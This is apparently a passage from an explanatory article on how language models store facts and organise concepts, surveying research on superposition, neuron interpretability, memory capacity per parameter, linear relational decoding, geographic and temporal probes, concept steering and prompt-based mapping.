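| Spain (0.6, 0.8) | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1 |

Every lookup now contains some interference, but the right city still has the highest score in each row, so a language model that picks the highest-scoring word still answers correctly. An inexact query can change that. If the query for Italy is (0.4, 0.9), Rome scores 0.9 and Madrid scores 0.96, so the answer is wrong.

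Interference is much weaker when vectors have many entries, because random directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular. Two random vectors of length 1 with d entries typically have a dot product of about 1/√d in size, or 0.016 when d is 4,096. If the values are random vectors too, each stored pair adds an error of about 1/d to the score of a wrong answer. The errors have random signs and partly cancel, so N pairs produce a total error of about √N/d. For 100,000 pairs, far more than the 4,096 keys that could be exactly perpendicular, the total is about 0.08, compared with a score of about 1 for the right answer.

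*Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories* (Nichani, Lee and Bietti, 2024) proved that a d × d matrix can store a number of random key-value pairs proportional to d², apart from logarithmic factors. If the keys are perpendicular, it can store only d pairs. The d² result assumes that each key has its own value. If many keys share a value, as when many countries share a language, the capacity of a single matrix may drop to d.

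This overlapping storage is called superposition. The term applies to concepts in activations as well as to facts in weights. A vector can represent more concepts than it has dimensions if their directions overlap only slightly and few of them are active at once. In the example, two numbers represent three countries. The first number is 1 for France and 0.6 for Spain, so a researcher who looked at it alone would find it responds to both.

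### Does each neuron have one job?

Until recently, many researchers thought that each neuron in a model represented one concept. Anthropic (2023) concluded that the neuron is not "a natural unit for human understanding", because many neurons respond to unrelated inputs. One common remedy was to train a second network, a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites a model's activations as a longer list of features, only a few of which are active at a time.

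*Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, October 2026) argued that researchers had misread the evidence. The best-known mixed neuron, from the early image-recognition model InceptionV1, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, Cammarata now thinks that it detects a V shape common to both. Almost none of the neurons in InceptionV1's last layer were easy to interpret, but 99% to 100% were easy to interpret after Cammarata improved the architecture without changing the model's size or training data. Neurons in smaller versions covered broader concepts, with one neuron for many kinds of car, for example, but didn't mix unrelated things.

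For language models, Cammarata relies on preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B that count each neuron's positive and negative activations as separate halves. About 90% of these halves had one main function, 7% had two related functions, and 2% to 4% remained unexplained. Some neurons that seemed to mix functions made sense once Cammarata watched them develop during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

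These percentages depend on what researchers count as one job and how weak an activation they include. A neuron that responds strongly to the Titanic also responds weakly to other voyages and steam engines. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Goodfire's technical follow-up, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested whether the weak activations matter. When they set the weakest 92.2% of expert-neuron activations in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B to zero on each run, the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9%. They still accept that some neurons really do have more than one job.

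Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, a study from Anthropic, looked at what a neuron adds to the output as well as what activates it. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B is active for two questions with little in common, one about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and one about the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases, the neuron adds support for the word "John". In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. This is compatible with the earlier observation that neurons respond to unrelated inputs, because it concerns what neurons add to the output.

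Individual neurons can have clear meanings without each fact having its own neuron. Shone and Dunlap usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, though most of those neurons represented concepts related to the fact.

Other results are mixed. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that describing a model's computation takes no more neurons than sparse-autoencoder features. But *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), which repeats the test of Tigges and colleagues on 23 open models, reports that larger models need more neurons for each token. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, while the number needed grew about twentyfold. According to *Media Monitor*, Chris Potts of Stanford regards Cammarata's essay as little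 more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that researchers currently understand less than 0.01% of the best models' inner workings.

The neurons in the models tested look much easier to interpret than researchers thought in 2023, but the models could still use superposition elsewhere, such as in the residual stream. Muse Glimmer has about 1.04 million neurons, but its residual stream has only 6,656 dimensions, so at most 6,656 of the neurons' output vectors can be perpendicular to each other. Even if each neuron represented only one concept, some of these vectors would have to overlap once the neurons represented more than 6,656 concepts.

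### How many bits fit in a parameter

If each neuron stored one fact, Muse Glimmer could hold about a million. Measurements of capacity suggest the number is far higher. These measurements are in bits. Choosing one of 1,024 equally likely options takes 10 bits, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024.

In *Physics of Language Models* (2024), Allen-Zhu and Li trained models on invented facts, which let them calculate how much information the data contained. When each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, models stored close to 2 bits per parameter, even without MLP layers. Rounding the weights to 8 bits each didn't reduce this, but rounding them to 4 bits cut it to 0.7 bits per parameter. An ordinary model stored only 1.3 times as much as a mixture of 32 experts with the same total size, although the mixture used just 8.8% of its parameters at each step.

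Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained models on random strings of tokens, which contain no patterns to learn, and measured how much each model shortened the description of its training data. Suppose a token is one of 1,024 equally likely options, so describing it takes 10 bits. If the trained model gives the right token a probability of ½, the description takes only 1 bit, and the model must be supplying the other 9. Morris and colleagues added up these savings over each dataset and used larger datasets until the total stopped rising.

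The amount memorised levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Across models of different shapes, with 80,000 to 6.9 million parameters, the average was 3.51 bits with 16-bit weights and 3.83 with 32-bit weights. Doubling the number of bits per weight therefore increased what the model could memorise by less than a tenth.

The number of bits a model stores per parameter depends on the task as well as the model, which at least partly explains why the two estimates differ. With random strings, anything that helps the model predict a token counts as storage, and the model has nothing else to learn. With facts, the model has to link a name to an attribute and produce the attribute when the name appears. The result also depends on how often training repeats each fact. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) followed the approach of Morris and colleagues, but with small transformers memorising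 random labels, and reported about 0.8 bits per parameter.

At 2 bits per parameter, a model with 7 billion parameters can hold 14 billion bits, which Allen-Zhu and Li estimate is more than the knowledge in English Wikipedia and textbooks. A founding year between 1500 and 2025 takes about 9 bits, so the model could hold about 1.6 billion of them. An answer that is one of a million people or places takes about 20 bits, so the model could hold about 700 million of those. Real models hold fewer facts because these figures include only the answers and leave no weights for grammar, reasoning or anything else.

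The capacity is still tiny compared with the training data. Morris and colleagues mention a model with 8 billion parameters trained on about 7 terabytes of text. At 3.6 bits per parameter, it could memorise about 3.6 gigabytes, or roughly 1/2,000 of that text. In their experiments on real text, models memorised individual passages until they ran out of capacity, then began to learn patterns that apply to many passages.

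### Building a memory by formula

One way to learn how a transformer could reach the measured capacities is to design its weights by hand. Nichani and colleagues considered a one-layer transformer that receives a subject and a relation, such as "France" and "capital", hidden among irrelevant tokens. They proved that it can answer every question correctly if the number of either attention weights or MLP weights grows roughly in proportion to the number of facts. Attention has to find the two relevant tokens in both cases, but its value matrices can also serve as the associative memory. The proof shows that facts don't have to be stored in MLP layers, though it doesn't show where a trained model stores them.

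Nichani and colleagues also analysed how a simplified attention model learns this task. The model first learns which answers go with a relation, regardless of the subject. In this "hallucination stage", as they call it, the model would answer a question about the capital of France with some capital, but not reliably with Paris.

In July 2026, *MLPs are Hebbians* gave a simpler recipe for an MLP that stores a chosen list of facts without any training:

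MLP(x) = B(Ax ⊙ Gx)

The matrices A and G contain random numbers, and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The matrix B is an associative memory like W above, except that its keys are the vectors Akᵢ ⊙ Gkᵢ instead of kᵢ. The random matrices have the useful effect of approximately squaring the match between a stored key and the query:

MLP(q) ≈ Σ vᵢ (kᵢ · q)²

In the three-country example, the interference from Madrid in the lookup for Italy would fall from 0.8 to 0.64, while the score for Rome would stay at 1. The proportional drop would be much larger for long random keys, where an overlap of 0.016 would shrink to about 0.0003.

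*MLPs are Hebbians* also measures how safe a stored fact is by its margin, the right answer's score minus a competitor's. For random keys and values, the smallest margin is at least

1 − C√(F log F / (md))

where F is the number of facts, m the number of neurons, d the length of a key and C a constant. The 1 is the signal and the rest is interference. To keep the margin constant, m × d, and with it the number of weights, has to grow slightly faster than the number of facts, which is close to the theoretical optimum.

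Any positive margin is enough if the query exactly matches a stored key. Inside a transformer, however, attention supplies a slightly inaccurate query, like (0.4, 0.9) above. When the researchers inserted fact-storing MLPs into a transformer block, the block answered reliably only once the margin was clearly above zero.

The formula only partly matches real models. Keys in language models cluster together instead of pointing in random directions, which increases interference. *MLPs are Hebbian Memories*, a summary by Garcia, Liu and colleagues of their own work, reports that trained MLPs still need 6 to 10 times fewer parameters than the formula to store the same facts. And because A and G are random, every neuron contributes to every fact and none has a recognisable function. This differs from what Cammarata reports in trained models, so the formula shows one efficient way to store facts,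 but probably not the way that training finds.

### Facts in the embeddings

In all these designs, a subject's vector is a label with no content of its own. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, studied models in which training can change those vectors too. In their account, the subject's vector contains the facts. A person's vector might be a sum of directions for "London", "physicist" and "English", and the MLP only selects the part that answers the question. If the relation "occupation" pushes the other parts below zero, the MLP's nonlinear step removes them.

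Ravfogel and colleagues proved that an embedding length proportional to R log N is enough for N subjects with R relations each. The model then needs fewer attention and MLP weights, but its total parameter count is about the same, because each subject has its own embedding and the embedding table grows with the number of facts.

They then trained one-layer transformers on random facts about 4,096 subjects. With 16 relations, the model learned all the facts once its embeddings had 128 numbers each. When they kept the embeddings at their random starting values, it needed at least 512.

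In their most direct test, they froze the trained MLP, invented a new set of random facts, and calculated new subject embeddings that encoded them. The MLP had never processed these facts, yet the model answered many of the questions correctly without further training. An MLP that worked as a lookup table would have failed. The errors of models that were too small also fit the account. In 78% to 84% of these errors, the model gave a fact about the right subject that answered a different question, such as a person's birthplace instead of their occupation.

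The same design needs more capacity to handle chains of facts. To answer "Who is the mother of the wife of x?" in one pass, a model needs either a very wide MLP or an embedding that already includes the answers to two-step questions. With 8 relations, the embedding would have to include 64 answers per subject instead of 8. If the model can write the wife's name first, it can look up her embedding and needs only the single-step facts.

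In pretrained models, the evidence is only correlational. Ravfogel and colleagues trained linear probes to predict the first token of an attribute from the vector at the last token of a subject's name. They tested the probes on facts from a Wikipedia-based dataset, using only facts the models had learned. The probes ranked the right token first 53% to 55% of the time, three to four times as often as always guessing the most common answer would. They worked best about three quarters of the way through the network and less well on the initial embeddings.

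That pattern suggests the lookup and selection accounts may both be partly right. No single row of the embedding table can contain the facts about a name that spans several tokens, so earlier layers have to supply them, as in the recall process described above. Later layers that only select one of these facts don't need to store them.

### Estimating a model's size from its answers

If facts take up space in the weights, how much a model knows should give some indication of its size. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) uses this idea to estimate the unpublished parameter counts of closed models from their answers alone.

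The test has 1,400 factual questions in seven levels of obscurity. Li removed the ambiguous ones and kept 1,311. The questions cover details that a model can't easily work out, such as the year a museum opened or the research field of a little-known computer scientist. Six reference models of increasing size define the levels. A question belongs to a level if that level's model answers it correctly and the next smaller model doesn't.

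Li then fitted a line to the scores of 93 open models with known sizes, from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters:

A = 0.159 log₁₀ N + β

Here A is accuracy averaged over the seven levels, N is the number of parameters in billions, and β is a constant. Each tenfold increase in size adds about 16 percentage points to accuracy, and size accounts for 91% of the variation in accuracy. The same line can be used to estimate a closed model's size from its score. Because the scale is logarithmic, a score 5 points higher doubles the estimate.

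To measure the error, Li left out each open model in turn and estimated its size from the others. The typical estimate was off by a factor of 1.48, and 72% were within a factor of 2. The 90% prediction interval extends a factor of about 3.2 above and below the estimate. Li's estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is 4.7 trillion parameters, with an interval of 1.5 to 15.1 trillion. That interval is probably too narrow, because very few of the open models are as large as a trillion parameters.

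The estimates depend on the observed relationship between model size and score, and on the assumption that closed models follow it too. Despite the method's name, a strict argument from information theory would establish very little. If each of the 1,311 answers contained 9 bits, a model could store them all in about 6,000 parameters at 2 bits per parameter.

Some evidence supports that assumption. Across 100 open models released between 2023 and 2026, newer models did not score measurably higher than older ones of the same size, while scores on reasoning tests rose quickly. For mixture-of-experts models, the total number of parameters predicted the score better than the number active at each step, as expected if all the experts store facts.

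But training can disrupt this relationship. Li's line gives an estimate of about 490 billion parameters for Nemotron-70B, seven times its real size, and 18 billion for Llama 4 Scout, which has 109 billion. Refusals also lower the estimate, because the test counts "I don't know" as ignorance. The estimate for Claude Opus 4.8 is 236 billion parameters, compared with about 1.3 trillion for the earlier Opus 4.6, and Li attributes the drop to more frequent refusals rather than a smaller model. The estimates depend on the scoring rule too. After an outside check found problems with the scoring in an earlier version, Li stopped deducting points for wrong answers, which can change a vendor's estimates by a factor of two or three.

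A model's score can change even when its weights stay the same. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 17.3 points higher when it reasoned before answering, which on Li's line corresponds to a model 12 times as large. An estimate based on a model's answers therefore depends both on how much knowledge the weights contain and on how much of it the model retrieves under the test conditions.

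## Do the weights organise concepts by how they relate?

Two models could store the same number of facts and answer the same questions about capitals, yet arrange those facts very differently. In one model, the vector for France might be no closer to the vector for Spain than to the vector for a brand of shoes. In the other, the vectors for the two countries might be close together, and the offset from France to Paris might match the offset from Spain to Madrid.

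The weights could organise concepts in several ways. Most simply, related concepts could have vectors that point in similar directions. A relation such as "capital of" might also correspond to one consistent direction, or to one linear map that works for every country. Categories might nest, so that the vector for "bird" combines what all animals have in common with something specific to birds. All of these are forms of latent organisation, meaning they structure how a model represents concepts but cannot be identified from any single answer.

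Most of the evidence comes from activations, so it may reflect the prompt as well as the weights. The embedding table and the final matrix are exceptions because they are themselves weights. In small transformers trained by Ravfogel and colleagues, a separate linear map for each relation recovered nearly every attribute from a subject's embedding, if the model was large enough. When the embeddings were frozen at random values, the maps did no better than chance. Training can therefore organise weights by relation, at least for artificial facts.

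### From word arithmetic to linear maps

The idea is older than transformers. Word2vec, a method from 2013, gives each word a single vector based on which words appear near it in text. Its best-known result is that the vector for king − man + woman is close to the vector for queen. Suppose the first number in a vector represents royalty and the second represents gender, with king at (1, 1), man at (0, 1) and woman at (0, −1). The result is (1, −1), which represents a female royal.

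Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, looked for something similar inside GPT-J. They took the vector s at the last token of a subject's name, such as "Miles Davis", from an intermediate layer. They then tried to predict the final vector, from which the model chooses "trumpet", with a formula that is the same for every musician:

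R(s) = βWs + b

The matrix W, calculated from the model itself, shows how much each number in the final vector changes when a researcher slightly changes each number in s, averaged over eight example facts. The vector b is a constant, and β corrects for W's underestimate of the size of the changes. If the model's real computation were strongly nonlinear, a formula based on eight musicians would fail on other musicians.

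Hernandez and colleagues started with more than 10,000 facts across 47 relations and tested the formula on those that GPT-J got right. For almost half of the relations, the formula gave the same first token as the full model more than 60% of the time. Adding a constant vector without multiplying by W, as in word2vec arithmetic, worked less well, so a relation in GPT-J usually involves more than adding a fixed vector.

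The formula failed badly for some relations. GPT-J could name the chief executives of 69 companies, but no linear method matched its answers more than 6% of the time. In most of the worst failures, the answers were names of people or companies. Hernandez and colleagues suggest there may be too many possible answers for one layer to encode linearly.

They also ran the formula backwards to calculate how the vector for Miles Davis would have to change for the model to answer "guitar". Relations that the formula predicted well were generally also easy to edit this way, with a correlation of 0.84 when the settings were chosen to make the edits work. The correlation was weaker with settings chosen for prediction.

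In *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation* (October 2026), Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues found the same wide range in a newer model, OLMo-3-7B. The linear formula matched the model on 87.5% of capitals but only 7.5% of people's fathers. To find out why, they built a readout of what the model is ready to produce after prompts like "France is known for" or "Miles Davis is known for", which don't mention any relation. The higher this readout ranked the model's answers for a relation, the better the linear formula tended to work for it (correlation 0.74 across 28 relations).

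Whether a relation looks linear depends largely on what is already prominent in the subject's vector. For example, a country's capital tends to be prominent in the country's vector, but the name of a person's father rarely is in theirs. The result also depends on how answers are scored. When asked about people's universities, the model began its answer with "University" for 54 of 91 people, so a formula could score well without distinguishing one university from another. Rohweder and colleagues also cite work showing that linearity varies with the model, the layer and the wording of the relation.

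### Maps of space and time

Places and dates allow a stricter test because their true arrangement is known. Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, ran names such as "Caspian Sea" and "Cleopatra" through Llama 2 models and saved the vector at each name's last token. They trained linear probes on these vectors to predict latitude and longitude, or a date. The table gives their results for the 70-billion-parameter model.

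| Dataset | Names | R² | Error | Error on held-out regions or periods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World places | 39,585 | 0.91 | 0.07 | 0.16 |
| US places | 29,997 | 0.86 | 0.12 | 0.19 |
| New York City places | 19,838 | 0.36 | 0.26 | 0.43 |
| Historical figures | 37,539 | 0.84 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Songs, films and books | 31,321 | 0.89 | 0.11 | 0.12 |
| News headlines | 28,389 | 0.75 | 0.18 | 0.20 |

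R² is the share of the variation that the probe predicts for names outside its training data. The error for a name is the share of names that the probe places closer to that name's correct position than the name itself, so 0.5 is chance. Nonlinear probes did hardly any better than linear ones.

The last column addresses the serious objection that the model might record only which country a place is in, and the probe could then learn each country's position from its training labels. In that case, the map would come from the probe. Gurnee and Tegmark therefore trained probes with a whole country, state, borough or period left out. Errors on the missing places more than doubled for the world map but stayed well below chance, while errors for places within New York City were close to chance. The probe tended to put a missing country in the right direction relative to others but at the wrong absolute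 position. Gurnee and Tegmark call this "weak evidence" that the model has learned spatial features itself. The evidence for time is stronger, because leaving out a decade or century barely affected the errors.

Asking the model for the coordinates before giving the name made little difference, so the name alone is enough for the weights to produce the map. But putting ten random tokens before the name made the probe noticeably worse.

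Gurnee and Tegmark acknowledge that none of this shows that the model uses the map. They also found individual neurons whose weights pointed in nearly the same direction as the probe and whose values tracked location or date. These neurons developed without coordinate labels, so they are better evidence than the probe alone that the direction is part of the model's computation.

### Circles and curves

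A linear probe can work even if the concepts lie on a curve. Months are a clear example. On a straight line from January to December, those two months would be the furthest apart, although they are neighbours in the calendar. A circle with the months in order, 30 degrees apart, puts December as close to January as February is. If each vector has length 1, the dot product is 0.87 for neighbouring months, 0 for months three apart and −1 for months six apart.

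Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, traced such shapes to how often words appear near each other. For two words i and j, they use the measure

M = (P_ij − P_i P_j) / (½(P_ij + P_i P_j))

where P_ij is the probability that both words appear in the same short stretch of text, and P_i P_j is what that probability would be if the words were unrelated. M is 0 for unrelated words and 1 for words that appear together three times as often as chance. Word2vec training produces vectors whose dot products approximate M.

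If M depends only on how many months apart two months are, the best vectors are combinations of sines and cosines. The slowest sine and cosine trace a circle, and faster ones add ripples. Years don't wrap around, so the same reasoning gives an open curve. For cities, it gives a layout from which a linear probe can read coordinates. Karkada and colleagues found the predicted shapes both in word vectors trained on Wikipedia and in large language models. *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (2026) fitted a curve to release dates in Llama 2 7B, using Gurnee and Tegmark's data. The straight timeline that a linear probe finds can therefore be a projection of a curve. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (2026) extended the theory to other symmetries and used it to explain a spherical layout of celestial objects.

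The circle of months remained even when Karkada and colleagues removed every sentence that mentioned two months. They attribute this to the many other words whose use varies with the seasons. If "snow" appears near both December and January, it links the two months even though they never appear together.

Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2025), in *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically*, report a related effect in trained sequence models, whose embeddings captured relationships between items that never appeared together in training. They argue that the usual explanations, such as pressure from the architecture or the training method, don't fully explain this geometry, because it appears even when a plain lookup table would be simpler. Co-occurrence, which explains a lot about word vectors, may therefore not explain everything about deeper models.

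Gurnee and Tegmark presented their maps as evidence that language models learn more than superficial statistics. The work on co-occurrence weakens that argument, because word2vec has no layers and learns only from pairs of words, yet its vectors also contain maps and timelines. Llama does organise places by location, but this doesn't show that it understands geography in any richer sense.

### Categories within categories

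*Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (Nava and Wyart, 2026) attributes a geometric prediction about nested categories to earlier work by Park and colleagues. Changing a bird into a fish should leave it just as much an animal, so the step from "bird" to "fish" should be perpendicular to "animal". For example, "animal" could be (1, 0), "bird" (1, 1) and "fish" (1, −1). The step from "bird" to "fish" is then (0, −2), which has no component along "animal".

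Nava and Wyart looked for this structure in word2vec and in the final matrix of Gemma 2B, so their evidence comes directly from weights. They took category trees from WordNet, a database of word meanings, and calculated the principal components of the word vectors, the directions along which the vectors vary most. In a small tree of organisms, the first component was roughly the same for every word. The second separated plants from animals, and the next two separated birds from fish and flowers from trees. The calculation used no category labels, so the tree couldn't have been imposed by a probe, although the researchers did choose the words. Nava and Wyart again explain the pattern by co-occurrence, since words closer in the tree appear together more often.

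Sakata, Ito and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, tested longer names and intermediate layers. They built linear maps from a member to its category, such as from Tokyo to Japan, using a method based on Hernandez and colleagues' work. They fitted the maps on some branches of each tree and tested them on others. For example, they fitted maps on places in Europe, the Americas and Oceania and tested them on places in Asia and Africa.

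The researchers measured accuracy, meaning how often they could read the right category from the activations, and what they call causality. To measure causality, they subtracted the direction for "part of France" from the vector for Paris, added the direction for "part of Germany", and checked whether the model then assigned Germany a higher probability than France.

| Domain | Llama 3.1 8B accuracy | Llama 3.1 8B causality | Qwen3 14B accuracy | Qwen3 14B causality |
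|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locations | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.76 | 0.55 |
| Research topics | 0.53 | 0.12 | 0.58 | 0.12 |
| People | 0.88 | 0.64 | 0.85 | 0.25 |
| Organisations | 0.96 | 0.52 | 0.90 | 0.46 |
| Organisms | 0.75 | 0.53 | 0.80 | 0.12 |

Two controls show that the structure is not an artefact of the method. Accuracy fell below 0.02 when Sakata and colleagues shuffled the category labels, and random changes of the same size almost never moved Llama 3.1 8B's prediction to the target. But in Qwen3 14B, an organism's category was easy to read and hard to change. The model may rely on other information for that answer, or the method may have found directions that only partly match the ones the model uses.

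The model also represents locations, people and organisms in different sets of directions rather than in one shared tree, although the layout within each set is similar. Changing a concept's immediate category only sometimes changed the model's predictions about broader categories to match.

### Do different models arrange concepts alike?

Researchers can check whether two models arrange the same words in the same way by comparing the dot products between the words' vectors in each model. If the table of dot products for the twelve months has the same pattern in both, the months have the same arrangement. Comparing the vectors' numbers directly wouldn't work, because the two models' vectors can have different numbers of entries, and rotating all of a model's vectors together changes the numbers but none of the relationships.

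By this measure, Karkada and colleagues found close agreement between simple word vectors and a large language model for months and years. One reason to expect this is that models trained on similar text learn from similar co-occurrence statistics. Another is a theoretical result, cited by Rohweder and colleagues, that under certain conditions a relation is linear either in all models that assign the same probabilities to text or in none of them. Real models only approximately meet that requirement, but in all seven models that Rohweder and colleagues tested, the prominence of an attribute predicted how linear its relation was.

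These comparisons cover months, years, cities and a few dozen relations, all of which appear in unusually regular patterns in the text. They don't show that two models arrange less regular concepts, such as justice or irony, in similar ways. An arrangement that two models share may also be wrong, because models trained on the same text can learn the same mistakes.

### Steering 512 concepts

Researchers have also looked for much vaguer concepts. In February 2026, *Science* published a study by Daniel Beaglehole, Adityanarayanan Radhakrishnan, Enric Boix-Adserà and Mikhail Belkin that covered 512 of them in five classes. According to MIT News' *Exposing biases, moods, personalities, and abstract concepts hidden in large language models*, the classes were fears (of marriage or buttons, for example), experts, moods, fondness for a place and personas such as Ada Lovelace.

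The fullest account of the test is in a follow-up paper, *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning* (Davarmanesh, Wilson and Radhakrishnan, 2026). For each concept, the researchers asked a model for its thoughts on general statements such as "Life is what you make of it." Half of the prompts began by introducing the concept, for example by telling the model to personify someone who is afraid of marriage. MIT News reports 100 prompts with the concept and 100 without, while Davarmanesh and colleagues describe 400 statements split into equal halves.

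An algorithm called a recursive feature machine then learned to tell the two sets of activations apart. It fits a predictor, measures which changes to the activations affect the prediction most, gives those directions more weight and fits the predictor again. The direction with the most weight at the end becomes the concept vector, and each layer has its own.

The researchers steered the model with these vectors at every token and nearly every layer. They then asked it five questions for each class, such as "What is the scariest thing in the world?", and used GPT-4o to judge whether each reply expressed the concept.

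When Davarmanesh and colleagues repeated the test on Llama 3.1 8B, success depended heavily on which token the activations came from. The original study used a formatting marker near the end of the prompt. Taking a marker two tokens earlier reversed some of the results:

| Class | Original marker | Earlier marker | Revised method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fears | 10.3% | 74.5% | 91.5% |
| Places | 20.0% | 76.7% | 95.6% |
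| Personas | 62.5% | 46.4% | 93.6% |
| Experts | 54.7% | 36.3% | 96.5% |
| Moods | 99.0% | 72.5% | 96.9% |
| Average | 49.3% | 61.3% | 94.8% |

The revised method chooses a token for each layer based on how strongly that token attends to the instruction, and accounts for the instruction affecting some prompts more than others. All the scores are somewhat inflated, because the researchers tried several steering strengths for each question and kept the best result. Even so, failing to steer a concept is poor evidence that the model has no direction for it, since a researcher using the original marker would have concluded that Llama had hardly any representation of fears.

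The study's preprint, *Toward universal steering and monitoring of AI models* (2025), reports that newer and larger models were easier to steer, and that the directions could be combined and transferred between human languages. UC San Diego's *A New Method to Steer AI Output Uncovers Vulnerabilities and Potential Improvements* mentions Chinese and Hindi, and notes that the researchers couldn't test closed models such as Claude. Of these results, the transfer between languages reveals the most about organisation, because it means a direction doesn't just represent particular English words. The steering scores don't measure how the 512 directions relate to each other, so the direction for fear of insects might be close to the one for fear of spiders, or might have little in common with it.

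### What steering leaves open

A probe can find structure that the model doesn't use. Steering partly addresses this problem. If adding a direction makes the model write like someone afraid of marriage, later layers must respond to that direction, though they may not rely on it in a normal run.

The path of an intervention partly determines how far it departs from a normal run. In Goodfire's *Steering Along Manifolds to Control Neural Networks*, researchers asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as which day comes five days after Sunday. The model's activations for the seven days formed a rough circle. When the researchers moved an activation in a straight line from Monday towards Friday, it cut across the circle, and some of the most likely outputs weren't days. When they moved it around the circle, the answer changed to Tuesday, then Wednesday, and so on to Friday. The outputs matched the order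 of the activations along the whole path, which is stronger evidence than a single successful intervention.

The choice of concepts is a harder problem to solve. Radhakrishnan compared searching without a target to fishing with a big net, and told MIT News that "we're going in with bait for the right species of fish". A search for 512 named concepts can find those concepts, but it can't show that they are the main ones the model uses or that the model divides up fears and moods as people do. The direction for fear of marriage might also include the effect of being told to play a role. Principal components avoid some of this problem because they need no labels, but someone still has to choose which words to analyse.

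Radhakrishnan also said that models "have these concepts in them, but they're not all actively exposed". For the 512 concepts, though, the researchers got the activations by asking for the concept in the prompt, so ordinary instructions could already bring out many of them.

The prompt can even create organisation that wasn't there before. Karkada and colleagues cite work in which a prompt listed words in the order of a random walk across a grid, and the model's activations for those words took on the shape of the grid. A researcher who saw only the activations might conclude that the weights arranged the words that way. The prompt is unlikely to have created the structure found for months and places, since that structure appears in fixed word vectors or when the prompt contains only a name. But it may have done so for concepts that researchers have tested only with elaborate prompts, including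 most of the personas and fears.

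## Can prompting alone recover that organisation?

Someone studying a closed model can't read its weights or activations, but thousands of related answers might still show how it organises concepts.

Suppose a researcher picks 1,000 towns and asks a model about every pair ("Is Oslo north of Rome?") in several wordings, without mentioning any latitudes. If the answers agree across wordings and form one accurate ordering, the weights are the obvious source, because no prompt contained the ordering and luck can't explain it.

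This is a good argument that the weights contain the information, but a weaker one about how they arrange it. A model that stored each of the 499,500 comparisons separately would give the same answers as one that ordered its vectors for towns by latitude. The ordered arrangement is more plausible because storing 1,000 latitudes takes far less space.

Some people who write a lot of prompts hold a looser version of the claim. They treat prompting as a way of navigating a model's concepts, where a few words, such as "lighthouse" and "grief", set a starting point and small changes in wording show which ideas are close together. They can be fairly confident that such prompts work and still have little confidence in the theory. That caution is sensible, because a reply to two words shows which ideas the model connects in that context, not how it represents them.

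### Filling in blanks

Researchers began by testing models on individual facts. *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* (2019), by Petroni and colleagues, introduced LAMA, a test that turns each fact into a sentence with a gap, such as "Dante was born in ___". LAMA scores a model by how highly it ranks the right word among all the words in a fixed list.

Many researchers treated accuracy on this test as a lower bound on what a model had stored, and tried to raise the bound by using a separate set of facts to search for better prompts. Zhong, Friedman and Chen (2021), in *Factual Probing Is [MASK]*, found that the search can also learn from those facts. If most of the people in the set were born in London, for example, the search may find a prompt that makes "London" a likely answer for anyone. Running the same search on a model with random weights would reveal this, because any success would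 have to come from the search.

*Negated and Misprimed Probes for Pretrained Language Models* (2019) describes two checks on wording. One adds a negation to the sentence, and the other puts a misleading word before it, as in "Talk? Birds can ___". The paper's subtitle, *Birds Can Talk, But Cannot Fly*, illustrates the errors. A model that completes the original sentence correctly may be responding to the word "birds" and ignoring the rest.

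### A map of land and water

LAMA tests facts one at a time. To find out how facts fit together, a researcher needs questions whose answers have a known arrangement, such as questions about geography. In *how does a blind model see the earth*, an online essay from 2025, an author called henry asked language models about points all over the globe. The prompt gave a latitude and longitude and, as quoted by Willison (2025) on a technology weblog, told the model to say only "Land" or "Water".

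A map takes about 16,200 prompts at the usual resolution of one point every two degrees. For each prompt, henry compared the probabilities of "Land" and "Water". If these were 0.6 and 0.2, the point would count as 75% land. For models whose probabilities weren't available, henry usually asked four times and used the share of "Land" answers. Each question was a separate conversation, so the model couldn't copy its earlier answers.

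The smallest Qwen 2.5 model, with 500 million parameters, drew a map that was all land. The 7-billion-parameter model drew separate blobs for the Americas, Eurasia and Oceania. A larger model drew rough versions of Africa and South America, and GPT-4.1 drew a map that henry called "extremely good".

If the models had only memorised the coordinates of particular places, henry argues, their maps should show spikes of land around cities. The smooth blobs suggest that the models have some notion of distance. But a crude formula that takes two numbers and returns "Land" or "Water" would also produce smooth shapes, and it needn't depend on what the model knows about Paris or Nairobi. One of the Qwen maps also had a cross where the latitude and longitude were the same number. No coastline looks like that, so the cross probably comes from how the model handles repeated numbers.

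Readers of the essay raised other objections. Public databases and Wikipedia articles list the coordinates of a huge number of places, so the training text may have contained much of the map. The GPT-4.1 map was good enough that henry suspected the model had been trained on synthetic geographical data. The method may also underestimate how much geographical information a model has stored. A person can know the shape of Australia without knowing what is at 25° S, 130° E, and one reader had earlier found that GPT-4 could write code that drew recognisable countries.

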